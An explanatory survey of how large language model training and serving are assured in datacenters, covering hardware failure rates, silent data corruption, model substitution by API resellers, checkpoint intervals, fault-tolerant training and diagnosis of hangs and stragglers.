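# End-to-end assurance of large language model training and inference in datacenters

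## What assurance of training and serving means

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Companies set the weights by training the network on trillions of words, then run the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called serving or inference. In datacenters, training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and serving can occupy thousands more for as long as the model is offered. Chips break, programs contain mistakes, and the company that runs the machines may have reasons to skimp on the work. Assurance gives the company itself, a paying customer or an outside inspector good reason to believe that the computation went as claimed.

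### One batch of text, from storage to answer

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. A program called the data loader reads a batch of tokens from storage and copies it to the GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many multiplications at once. A server with several GPUs, often eight, is called a node. Normally, one worker process drives each GPU. Engineers number these processes and call each one a rank.

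In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through the network's layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. For each token that actually came next, the program takes −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and averages these values over the batch to get the loss. A *p* of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a *p* of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

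A single GPU would need many years for this, so engineers divide the work. Under data parallelism, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and process different examples. The *D* copies produce *D* different gradients, but the copies must stay identical, so the groups compute the average *g* = (*g*₁ + … + *g*_D)/*D* before changing any weights. They compute it with an all-reduce, the best-known collective operation. A collective operation is a communication step that every rank in the group must join and that no rank can complete until all have contributed.

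Large models also exceed the memory of one GPU. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer across several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to different GPUs, and each GPU sends its intermediate results to the next. A run that splits each layer across eight GPUs, divides the layers into four blocks and trains 32 copies of the model has 8 × 4 × 32 = 1,024 ranks, or 128 nodes of eight GPUs. If one rank computes a wrong gradient, averaging spreads the error to all 32 copies.

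The optimizer step then changes the weights. In its simplest form, it subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, *θ* ← *θ* − *ηg*, where *θ* is the weights, *η* is the step size and *g* is the gradient. Commonly used optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a bad gradient also affects later steps. The cycle repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Periodically, the job writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state from which training can restart.

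Engineers must convert the final checkpoint before anyone can use it. They merge the pieces that different ranks held, rearrange them for the serving software, and often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This last change, called quantization, halves the memory the weights occupy and slightly alters the model's answers. When a user's request arrives, the serving software splits it into tokens, usually groups it with other people's requests, and runs only the forward pass. It picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The user ordinarily has no direct way to tell which weights produced the answer.

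### Claims, faults and failures

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and two partner bodies define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved" in *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the first part of the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. The definition is not specific to AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. "The training run went well" is too vague to qualify, but "After every optimizer step from 10,000 to 20,000, all copies of the model held identical weights" comes much closer.

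Evidence such as logs, test results and audits supports a claim only through an argument. ISO calls an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In a datacenter, it is easy to build a valid argument on a log file and much harder to show that the log file is accurate. The ISO document does not cover services operated on an ongoing basis. Its vocabulary still helps with serving, but a claim about a served model has to hold for each new request, possibly after an unannounced update.

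*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) is the usual source of terms for what goes wrong. It defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or presumed cause of an error. For example, a defective multiplying circuit in a GPU is a fault, which lies dormant until the circuit receives a pair of numbers that triggers it. The resulting wrong value in a gradient is an error. It may do no harm, for instance if the program overwrites it before using it. If it affects the weights and the model starts giving wrong answers, users see a failure.

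The same chain repeats at every level of a system, because the failure of a component is a fault for whatever depends on it. A GPU that delivers a wrong product has failed as a GPU, and for the training job that failure is a fault. A training job that delivers a damaged checkpoint has failed in turn, and the serving system inherits the damage as a fault of its own, perhaps months later and in another building. (ISO's document orders two of the terms the other way round: there a failure is an event that results in a fault. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily take cause for effect.)

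ISO also notes that different communities use the word "assurance" differently, and some network engineers use it for performance monitoring alone. *Demo* (Gupta, Banka and colleagues, 2025), a short paper from the network-equipment maker Juniper Networks, presents an "end-to-end assurance framework" that finds out why a training job has slowed down or failed, but it describes no check that the chips calculated correctly. That usage is too narrow for anyone who relies on the resulting model, because they need the weights to be the ones that the training procedure should have produced, and a cluster can meet every speed target while corrupting them. Avižienis and colleagues list integrity, the absence of improper alterations to a system's state, alongside availability and reliability as attributes of a system that people can justifiably trust. ISO's definition of assurance also applies to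 any claim people need to depend on, including the claim that the calculations are correct.

### Four questions about one computation

*Did the job finish?* Suppose a node loses power and a training program stops after 90,000 of its 100,000 planned steps. Each completed step took the usual time, gave correct numbers and followed the agreed recipe, so checks on those steps find no problems. To detect the early stop, someone has to compare the number of steps completed with the number planned.

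*Did it run at the expected speed?* An overheating GPU lowers its clock rate to cool down. If 1,023 ranks need five seconds for their share of a step and the last one needs six, the others have to wait for it at the all-reduce, so the step takes the whole cluster six seconds. At that rate, a run planned for 60 days takes 72, though the final weights can be identical to those of a healthy run. Engineers call the slow rank a straggler and find it by timing.

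Assurance includes checking that the hardware computed the right numbers. Some defective chips return wrong results without an exception, crash or warning, a failure called silent data corruption. A training job can run the agreed program, finish on schedule and report success, but still produce damaged weights.

These three cases correspond fairly closely to what Avižienis and colleagues call halt, timing and content failures. Silent corruption is also unsignaled in their terms, meaning that no detection mechanism raises a warning.

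*Was it the promised computation?* A provider could sell access to a model with 70 billion weights but answer from one with 8 billion. The service would stay up, respond faster than the larger model should, and do the arithmetic correctly. Nobody could detect the substitution by inspecting the computation without knowing what the provider had promised.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such gaps in "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Many researchers use these services. The study traced 17 of them through 187 academic papers and audited three in depth. It tested 24 endpoints, each being one model offered by one service, and 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to specially written questions with the replies of known models. On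 MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers.

A gap that wide is hard to explain by chance, but the three services were not a random sample. Zhang and colleagues chose them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and do not extend the endpoint results to the other 14. Lower scores alone show that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official model, but not why. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of a swap, but does not prove one or show what the operator intended.

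### Honest and dishonest operators

Which checks will work depends on whether the provider substituted the model intentionally. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may replace the advertised model on purpose or by accident. It might install a cheaper model to widen its margin, or reroute requests to a different version without telling anyone because the right one is overloaded.

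The older taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues divides human-made faults into malicious and nonmalicious ones, and the nonmalicious class includes deliberate decisions made for economic reasons. Quantizing a model to save memory without disclosing it could fall into either class. For someone designing a check, a more practical distinction is whether the operator would tamper with the evidence to make the check pass. An honest operator would want the check to find any faulty machines.

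A customer can test a served model by sending it a fixed list of questions with known answers every hour. If an honest provider has loaded a damaged file of weights, the answers may well change, alerting the customer. But Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider can defeat this test by recognizing the questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Checks during training have the same weakness. Running one calculation on two GPUs and comparing the results is a good way to expose a defective chip, but an operator who controls both machines can falsely report a match.

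Researchers who design for the dishonest case therefore first state whom they distrust. They usually use "prover" for the party that performs the computation and "verifier" for the party that checks it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes that the trainer is malicious and has full user-level control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. It trusts the verifier, who also has access to the complete starting state of the training run. *OVIG* (2026) addresses an operator who would behave well only on the stretches of training it expected to be checked. It selects those stretches at random, and only after the operator has finished training and committed to its records.

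Schemes also differ in how dishonest they assume a participant might be. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing served models, assumes a provider that cheats to lower its computing costs or inflate its bills, and excludes one that would spend extra computation to serve a different model. That assumption is reasonable for a customer worried about value for money, but would be much less reassuring to a government worried about a saboteur, who might willingly spend the extra computation. *OVIG* similarly assumes that all participants maximize their expected payoff, and also that most members of its checking committee are honest. Each scheme's guarantee holds only under its own assumptions, so two schemes that both "detect cheating" may protect against quite different adversaries.

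A check strong enough to catch a dishonest operator often misses accidental faults. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, can make it harder for an operator to swap the program unnoticed, but a defective multiplier will still corrupt the program's results. Methods that repeat part of the computation can in principle catch both problems, though a mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was a faulty chip or a dishonest operator.

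### What a correct run leaves open

According to ISO, assurance can justify two kinds of confidence: that a system, as specified, meets real needs, and that the system, as built and operated, meets its specification. Evidence about training and serving computations bears on the second. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification.

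For a language model, the specification includes the training data and the training objective. If the data teach the model to give dangerous advice, or the objective rewards answers that flatter the user, the model will learn those flaws even on hardware that works perfectly. All four questions can have good answers and the model can still do harm. Evidence that a model behaves well therefore has to come from studying its behaviour, not from a signed and fully verified training record.

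The two kinds of evidence are connected, because a behavioural test describes only the model that answered it. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmfulness of replies from their shadow endpoints, and the scores ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A researcher who ran a safety test through one of those endpoints and published the result under the official model's name could have understated or exaggerated that model's risks, with no way to tell which.

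## Failures that stop a training run

When one GPU in a large training job fails, the whole job usually stops. The other ranks finish their share of the step, reach the all-reduce and wait for the missing gradient. After a set time, the communication software times out and the program exits with an error. In *Resilient AI Building Fault Tolerant AI Systems*, a set of slides from Meta, Rabinovitsj contrasts this with traditional datacenter infrastructure, where a single failure does little harm.

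Engineers call such a job synchronous because it can advance only while all ranks are healthy. The remaining ranks cannot easily continue without the failed one. Under tensor or pipeline parallelism, the failed rank held a part of the model that no other GPU in its copy has. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that collective libraries also tend to fix the list of members at startup. Removing one member therefore forces every rank to set up its connections again. The standard remedy is to replace the broken server, restart all ranks from the last checkpoint and repeat the steps completed since then.

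### Failure rates and job size

Suppose each GPU, along with its share of the servers, cables and software around it, causes *λ* interruptions per hour on average, and interruptions are independent. A job on *N* GPUs then averages *Nλ* interruptions per hour, so the mean time between failures is *M* = 1/(*Nλ*), and doubling the number of GPUs halves it. The chance of running for a time *t* without an interruption is e^(−*t*/*M*). The product *N* × *M*, in GPU-hours per interruption, is the same at every job size, so it is convenient for comparing clusters.

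Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which it released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Planned maintenance caused 47 of them, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours. This is one unexpected interruption per roughly 50,700 GPU-hours, or almost six years on a single GPU. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of running for a full day without an unexpected interruption, while a job on 1,024 GPUs would have a 62% chance.

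GPU faults caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which is 35.3%, not the 30.1% given in the article. Faults in HBM3, the fast memory mounted beside the GPU's processor, caused another 72, or 17.2%, as the article correctly reports. Together they make up 52.5%, consistent with the "half" in the headline. The article also puts all GPU problems at 58.7%, but if that total includes the mistaken 30.1%, the correct figure is nearer 64%. Other causes included software bugs, network cables and network adapters. Only two CPUs failed in the 54 days, and automation handled all but three of the incidents without significant manual work. Meta (2025) attributes over 66% of Llama 3's training interruptions to hardware.

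The causes of interruptions change as engineers fix the most common ones. Salpekar and colleagues list the interruptions of a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU computation, once the top cause, fell to 7.4% of interruptions after Meta addressed specific failure modes and aggressively removed misbehaving GPUs. HBM3 memory was then the top cause, at 22.9%. Devices on the PCIe bus, which connects components inside a server, rose from a negligible share to 18.0%, partly because a firmware bug left storage drives unable to accept writes. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 83,500 GPU-hours per interruption, clearly more than in the Llama 3 run.

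### Measured and projected intervals

Engineers at Meta also studied the company's research clusters, the larger of which has about 16,000 GPUs. They measured a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, and projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs, since jobs of those sizes would not have fitted on either cluster. The model behind the study is the *M* = 1/(*Nλ*) rule above. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a critical note that shares its title with the study, observes that this model, though heavily formalized, amounts to treating a supercomputer as nodes connected in series, so that any one failure stops the whole system.

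However, the measured and projected figures imply different failure rates per GPU. Both projections work out at about 30,000 GPU-hours per interruption, compared with about 8,100 for the 1,024-GPU jobs. Scaling up from those jobs would have predicted a failure every half hour at 16,384 GPUs. Llama 3 training ran for 3.1 hours between interruptions on that many GPUs, so both predictions were too pessimistic. The research clusters ran many different jobs at once on older GPUs, and one cluster's failure rate evidently does not predict another's well.

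Salpekar and colleagues' figure of 18 minutes between failures on 100,000 GPUs has the same problem. They call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. Scaling the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate in proportion to the number of GPUs would give about 50 minutes. Either the larger cluster was much less reliable per GPU, or the 18 minutes comes from a different, more cautious calculation.

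Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several buildings. Meta trained a model called Muse Wonder on its first phase. ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying a report in The Register, writes that Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, and about 11 a day a year later. The count covers almost any fault that sends a job back to its last good checkpoint, so most of the interruptions may not have been GPU failures.

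*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account of 19 October, reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for the Muse Wonder runs, and more than 54,000 after later firmware fixes and other changes. These numbers are hard to reconcile with 11 interruptions a day, which would mean about 17,500 GPU-hours between interruptions. The daily figure may cover a different period or a wider set of jobs. Meta's reported goal of two interruptions a day agrees with its stated target of 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions.

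| Job or cluster | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research clusters | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | Measured |
| Meta research clusters | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 29,500 | Projected |
| Meta research clusters | 131,072 | 14 minutes | 30,600 | Projected |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 | Measured |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 | Measured |
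| Meta at 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | Unclear |
| Prometheus, early | per 8,000 | 86 seconds | 190 | Second-hand |
| Prometheus, a year later | per 8,000 | 2.2 hours | 17,500 | Second-hand |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | not given | not given | 47,000 | Meta's own figure |

After the first year, Prometheus has been about as reliable per GPU as the Llama 3 cluster was in 2024. Jobs have grown much faster than reliability has improved. Meta plans to run about a million GPUs in lockstep, and at 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a job using all of them would stop every 3.2 minutes.

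### Goodput

Interruption counts do not measure how much training a cluster gets done, so operators also report goodput. *Fault-tolerant training*, by the cloud company Nebius, defines it as the share of total training time in which the job makes real progress. Saving checkpoints, restarting and repeating lost steps all lower goodput, even though the GPUs may be busy throughout. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for Muse Wonder's pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and above 90% for the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model learns from rewards for good outputs.

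Definitions of goodput vary, which affects comparisons between reported figures. Meta's research-cluster study, for instance, applied the term to all jobs' combined use of the whole cluster. Prometheus keeps 8 of every 72 GPUs idle as spares, according to ServerNews, so at most 88.9% of the installed GPUs are training at any moment. A goodput above 90% is therefore possible only if Meta excludes the spares from the calculation, at least for the reinforcement learning runs. If the same share of spares applied throughout, 85% goodput on the active GPUs would be about 76% of what the installed hardware could deliver.

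### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let *δ* be the time for which a save pauses the job and *τ* the training time between saves. The job spends a fraction *δ*/*τ* on saving. A failure arrives, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *τ*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M*, so repeated work costs a fraction *τ*/(2*M*). The total loss is

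*w* = *δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*).

Its derivative with respect to *τ* is −*δ*/*τ*² + 1/(2*M*). Setting this to zero gives the best interval, *τ* = √(2*δM*). At that interval, the loss is √(2*δ*/*M*), half from saving and half from repeated work.

If a job fails every 3.1 hours (186 minutes) on average, as Llama 3's did, and each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and the loss is about 10%. If each save pauses the job for only one second, the best interval falls to about 2.5 minutes and the loss to 1.3%. Engineers can get close to a one-second pause by copying the GPUs' contents into ordinary server memory, which the servers then write to storage in the background. This only helps if another machine also holds a copy, because a server that fails loses whatever was in its memory.

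The formula assumes that both the save and the interval are short compared with *M*. With 14 minutes between failures, it gives an interval of 5.3 minutes and a loss of 38%, but a failure then often strikes before the next save has finished, sometimes twice in a row. A more exact calculation accounts for these repeated attempts. To keep *τ* of work, the job must run for *τ* + *δ* without a failure, which takes *M*(e^((*τ*+*δ*)/*M*) − 1) on average if failures are independent. With 14 minutes between failures, the job needs 7.9 minutes to secure 5.3 minutes of progress, a loss of about a third. For the Llama 3 example, both calculations give a loss of 10%.

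Both calculations leave out the time spent restarting. If each restart takes *R* minutes, restarts use roughly another *R*/*M* of the time, however often the job saves. Ten-minute restarts use about 5% of the time at Llama 3's failure rate, and more than half at one failure every 18 minutes.

### Restarting everything, or replacing one GPU

Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs. Returning all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting them again took up to five minutes. Reconnecting the ranks took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to compile code and refill its queue of training data. The tests were too large to repeat, so the individual timings are noisy, but the team estimated that a full restart takes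 up to ten minutes.

If a job fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart, it trains for eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. It makes new progress for even less of the time, because it spends some of those eight minutes repeating lost steps. Restarting works well enough on smaller jobs. The 32,000-GPU job spent 95–97% of its time training, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. A job on a million GPUs would be interrupted about every three minutes, so a ten-minute restart would rarely finish before the next failure.

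Spare GPUs shorten the restart after a failure. In Meta's Prometheus, fast NVLink connections join 72 GPUs into a group called an NVLink domain, with 64 working and eight kept as spares. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* also describes the eight spares per domain. When a GPU fails, the job still stops and reloads a checkpoint, but a spare on the same fast connections is ready to replace it. Before Meta introduced the spares, one failed GPU could halt training on its whole rack.

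This reserve takes up 11% of the GPUs. If spares save five minutes per failure, they recover less than 3% of the time on a job like Llama 3, with one failure every 3.1 hours, but 28% on a job using 100,000 GPUs, with one every 18 minutes. On that saving alone, a reserve of this size would be worthwhile only for the larger job. Salpekar and colleagues kept a much smaller reserve, with only a few standby GPUs for the whole job. But a standby in another rack has no NVLink connection to the damaged group, so on a cluster like Prometheus it could not replace an individual failed GPU.

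### Continuing with fewer GPUs

A data-parallel training job holds several complete copies of the model, so it can in principle lose one and keep going. Salpekar and colleagues built FT-HSDP, a system that does this. Their largest test used 12 copies, called replicas, each training on 8,192 GPUs. If a GPU stops responding for 60 seconds, the others treat its replica as failed. The GPUs in each remaining replica then check whether they all received the complete gradients for the current step. If they did, they update their weights. Otherwise, they discard the gradients and retry the step. Training continues on 11 replicas while the system rebuilds the twelfth.

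The repaired replica has to rejoin without making the others wait. While the other replicas compute a step, it copies their weights and optimizer state from the end of the previous step. It contributes zero to the gradient sum, then applies the same update as the others. Its weights now match theirs, so it can do its share of the next step.

The paper reports that this reduces the total stall per failure from 10 minutes to three and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. The calculation printed for the 80% multiplies by 11/18, which would give 68%. The correct factor is 11/12, the share of replicas still working, which does give 80%. More seriously, the three minutes is partly a prediction. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when it lost a replica and another 100 seconds when the replica returned. The reported total assumes that two fixes made after the test will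 remove 90 seconds, but the team had not yet rerun the test. With the measured stalls, effective training time is about 72%, still far higher than when everything restarts.

Dropping a replica also changes the training, because the steps taken without it use less data. To see whether this harms the model, Salpekar and colleagues repeatedly removed replicas during training runs on 256 GPUs. The loss fluctuated for a while, but the final models were indistinguishable from those of undisturbed runs in loss and on tests such as coding. Multiplying the step size by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. These models had three billion active weights, while the model in the full-scale test had several trillion, and that test was short and run only once. Salpekar and colleagues say it is questionable whether small experiments predict what happens at full scale.

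Another approach, *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives each portion of the data to more than one group of GPUs. If a node fails, another group can supply the missing gradient and the step loses no data. This requires two to three times the computation, which is a lot for a job that seldom fails. The overhead of ordinary replication grows with the number of copies, and in simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, SPARe cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary replication. These results do not show that SPARe would beat a system like FT-HSDP.

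Nonuniform tensor parallelism keeps a damaged replica running on its remaining GPUs. Normally, each GPU in a group of 64 holds 1/64 of every layer. If one fails, the software divides the layers among the other 63, and the replica processes slightly fewer examples per step so that it finishes at the same time as the others. The advantage grows with the size of the group. If one GPU in a thousand is broken and each broken GPU disables its whole group, groups of eight lose about 0.8% of the cluster, but groups of 72 lose about 7%. Because the damaged replica divides its layers differently from the others, the software must match up the pieces before averaging the gradients.

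*MeCeFO* (2025) points out that existing fault-tolerance methods mostly try to carry out the chosen training algorithm exactly, despite failures. *MeCeFO* gives up exactness to save computation and memory, and FT-HSDP departs from the chosen algorithm whenever it trains on 11 replicas. An inspector can't establish which updates such a run made just from knowing that it finished, and would also need a record of which replicas took part in each step.

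### Finished runs with wrong weights

These methods handle detected failures but do not check whether the values they preserve are correct. FT-HSDP treats the replicas with the highest step number as healthy, so if a defective chip has already corrupted their weights, a returning replica copies the corrupted weights and then matches them exactly. Restarting from a checkpoint saved after the corruption also restores the corrupted weights.

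Numerical problems, including silent data corruption, caused 37 of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. That count includes only problems that produced an obviously invalid number or that engineers found when they tested the model. Undetected corruption could have remained in the finished weights.

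## Monitoring a cluster and locating the fault

A spare can replace a broken server in minutes, but only after someone works out which server is broken. Many failures leave a clear sign, such as an error message from a crashed program or a dead GPU missing from its server's list of devices. In a hang, the job stops making progress while its processes keep running, so neither sign appears. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports about 55,000 interruptions over three months, including deliberate restarts, and 9.9% of all these interruptions were hangs.

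Hangs are hard to trace because one stalled rank blocks all the others at the next collective operation, so every rank shows the same symptom.

### Eight ranks and a missing entry

Suppose eight ranks train together and number the collective operations they enter. All eight complete operation 411. Rank 5 then gets stuck reading its next batch from storage, while the other seven enter operation 412, an all-reduce, and wait. If the job uses the training library PyTorch with its default time limit, a watchdog program stops it with an error after ten minutes. Rank 2 entered the all-reduce first, so it times out first and the error message lists its number. An engineer who relies on that message could replace rank 2's healthy GPU instead of investigating rank 5's storage read.

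PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* explains this error and the tool for investigating it. On each rank, the flight recorder keeps a list of recent collective operations. An entry gives the operation's number, type and data size, the code that requested it, and whether the GPU has started or completed it. When one rank times out, PyTorch alerts the others over a separate connection, and every rank saves its list. A program called fr_trace then lines up the lists by operation number:

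| Rank | Operation 411 | Operation 412 if rank 5 is stuck | Operation 412 if rank 5 skipped ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, 6, 7 | all-reduce, completed | all-reduce, started | all-reduce, started |
| 5 | all-reduce, completed | no entry | all-gather, started |

In the third column, rank 5 never reached the all-reduce. In the last column, rank 5 skipped the all-reduce and went straight to the next operation. Something similar happened at Meta when faulty code made some ranks skip an operation that combined accuracy figures. If all eight lists showed the same operation started but not completed, the network would be the most likely cause.

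The lists show which rank is missing but often not why. A stuck data loader and a hung GPU can look the same in the lists, so engineers also need to see what each rank's main program was doing at the time.

Across Meta's machines, almost all of these timeouts happened because ranks were out of sync, so a longer time limit would not have helped. PyTorch attributes more than 60% of them to the programs running on the CPUs and 20–30% to the network or hardware. ByteDance found nearly the reverse in one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, where infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs and user code caused the other five. The two samples are not directly comparable because three of the four training systems in Meta's count serve recommendation models, and ByteDance's "infrastructure" includes system software. The cause matters because replacing a machine fixes a hang only if that machine caused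 it.

### What each layer can show

The flight recorder covers only the collective library. Operators also collect telemetry, meaning continuous measurements and logs, from the layers above and below it.

| Layer | Typical telemetry | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Step time, loss, accuracy | Training has slowed, stopped or gone visibly wrong | Which rank started the problem |
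| Collective library | Operations each rank entered, with sizes and states | A rank is missing or entered the wrong operation | Why that rank went astray |
| GPU | Utilization, temperature, power, memory errors | A GPU is overheating or reporting a fault | Whether a GPU is idle through its own fault or waiting for another |
| Network card | Link status, packet loss, connection counters | One server's link is failing | Where else on the path packets are getting lost |
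| Switch | Port statistics, samples of passing packets | A port is congested or down | Which training operation the packets belong to |

Frequent checks on the lower layers detect faults sooner. ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for managing training jobs, detects an operating-system fault in about 2 seconds, a missing GPU in 10 and a crashed network card in 30. Without these checks, the job would wait for the ten-minute timeout. Slowdowns are harder to locate because GPU activity, storage reads and network traffic all drop together across the whole job.

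### Juniper's framework

The Juniper framework that Gupta and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 combines telemetry from all these layers. It first builds a dependency graph that links each job to its GPUs, servers, network cards and switches by matching labels in the telemetry. The job's logs contain the identifiers of its GPUs, the network-card measurements contain the server's name, and the switches' packet records contain source and destination addresses.

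It then monitors a service-level expectation for each layer, which is the percentage of time in a given window that the layer's measurements stay within acceptable bounds. If a GPU runs too hot for six minutes in an hour, it scores 90% for that hour.

When the framework detects an anomaly, it starts a root-cause analysis. A statistical method ranks the most abnormal measurements. A language model from OpenAI, given a few worked examples, then writes an explanation and suggests remedies. In the published example, it attributed the anomaly to poor GPU utilization and network congestion, and one of its suggestions was to distribute the work differently.

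Engineers can also trace the path between two GPUs. Each network connection has a number that appears in both the switches' packet records and the collective library's logs. The framework uses this number to match a stream of packets to the job that sent it and to reconstruct its route.

The evidence for all this is a demonstration on eight nodes with one RTX A6000 GPU each, running BERT, a small language model from 2018. Gupta and colleagues also experimented with other models. They write that the analysis can accurately identify the bottleneck, but they don't report how many faults they tested, how many were diagnosed correctly or how often the analysis raised false alarms. Without those figures, an operator can't tell whether a diagnosis is correct or just links measurements that happened to change together. Meta has also tried AI agents for diagnosing timeouts, a task that can take experts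 hours. The abstract of its talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, reports strong early results without numbers.

### Where stragglers come from

A job with a straggler keeps running, so nothing times out. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast ByteDance's jobs would have run without stragglers. They analyzed 3,079 jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. A profiling tool had recorded the start and end times of the main operations, by default in one step out of ten.

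The first task was to separate slow communication from waiting. If seven ranks enter an all-reduce at 0 seconds, the eighth enters at 1.0 and the operation ends at 1.2, the transfer took only 0.2 seconds. Lin and colleagues therefore timed each transfer from the moment the last rank joined. They then gave all operations of the same type the same duration, using the mean for computation and the median for communication, and simulated the job again with its operations in the required order. If *T* is the simulated time with the recorded durations and *T*_ideal the time with equal ones, the slowdown is

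*S* = *T*/*T*_ideal,

and the job wastes a fraction 1 − 1/*S* of its GPU-hours. A slowdown of 1.25 wastes 20%. As a check, the team deliberately slowed one GPU by three different amounts. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours in the study. Broken machines were rarely the main cause. Lin and colleagues simulated restoring only the slowest 3% of workers to normal speed, and this recovered more than half of the lost time in only 1.7% of the straggling jobs. Those jobs, however, had an average slowdown of 3.04.

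More often, some ranks had more work than others. The last pipeline stage also computes the loss, and in 39.3% of jobs that stage accounted for most of the slowdown. Uneven text lengths affected another 21.4%, by the study's estimate. The time needed to process a text grows roughly with the square of its length, so one text of 32,000 tokens takes about 32 times as long as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. A third cause was that Python, the language of the training programs, occasionally halts a program for a fraction of a second to free memory, and each rank pauses at a different moment. On one job, making all ranks pause together every 500 steps increased speed by 12.6%.

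Faulty machines may matter more on other clusters, because ByteDance screened its machines with health checks and had ample network capacity. The study covered 38.2% of the jobs and 56.4% of the GPU-hours, and it excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times. It also could not properly measure stragglers inside a tensor-parallel group.

ByteDance now runs part of the analysis on live jobs with a tool called SMon. It draws a grid with a job's data-parallel copies along one axis and its pipeline stages along the other, and colors each cell by its slowdown. A faulty machine and an overloaded last stage produce different patterns. In its first month, SMon helped engineers locate faulty machines in three cases.

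### Comparing ranks that do the same work

A healthy rank can be slower than its neighbors because it has longer texts to process, so comparing ranks is informative only if they do the same work. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) compares ranks across the model copies that data parallelism already provides. Suppose eight ranks hold four copies of a model, with each layer split between two GPUs. Ranks 0, 2, 4 and 6 hold one half of every layer, and ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7 hold the other. Rank 4 should therefore behave like ranks 0, 2 and 6, but not necessarily like rank 5. If a group has only two peers and they differ, the comparison can't show which is at fault. In a larger group, SCOUT treats the majority as healthy and the outliers as suspects.

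To diagnose hangs, SCOUT runs an observer on the CPU beside each rank. Each rank records which collective operation it is about to enter. If progress stops, the observers compare these records over a separate connection that still works when the training connection is blocked. If a minority of ranks were about to enter a different operation, SCOUT diagnoses a software problem, and the job can restart on the same machines. If all the records match, the machines and network need testing before the job restarts.

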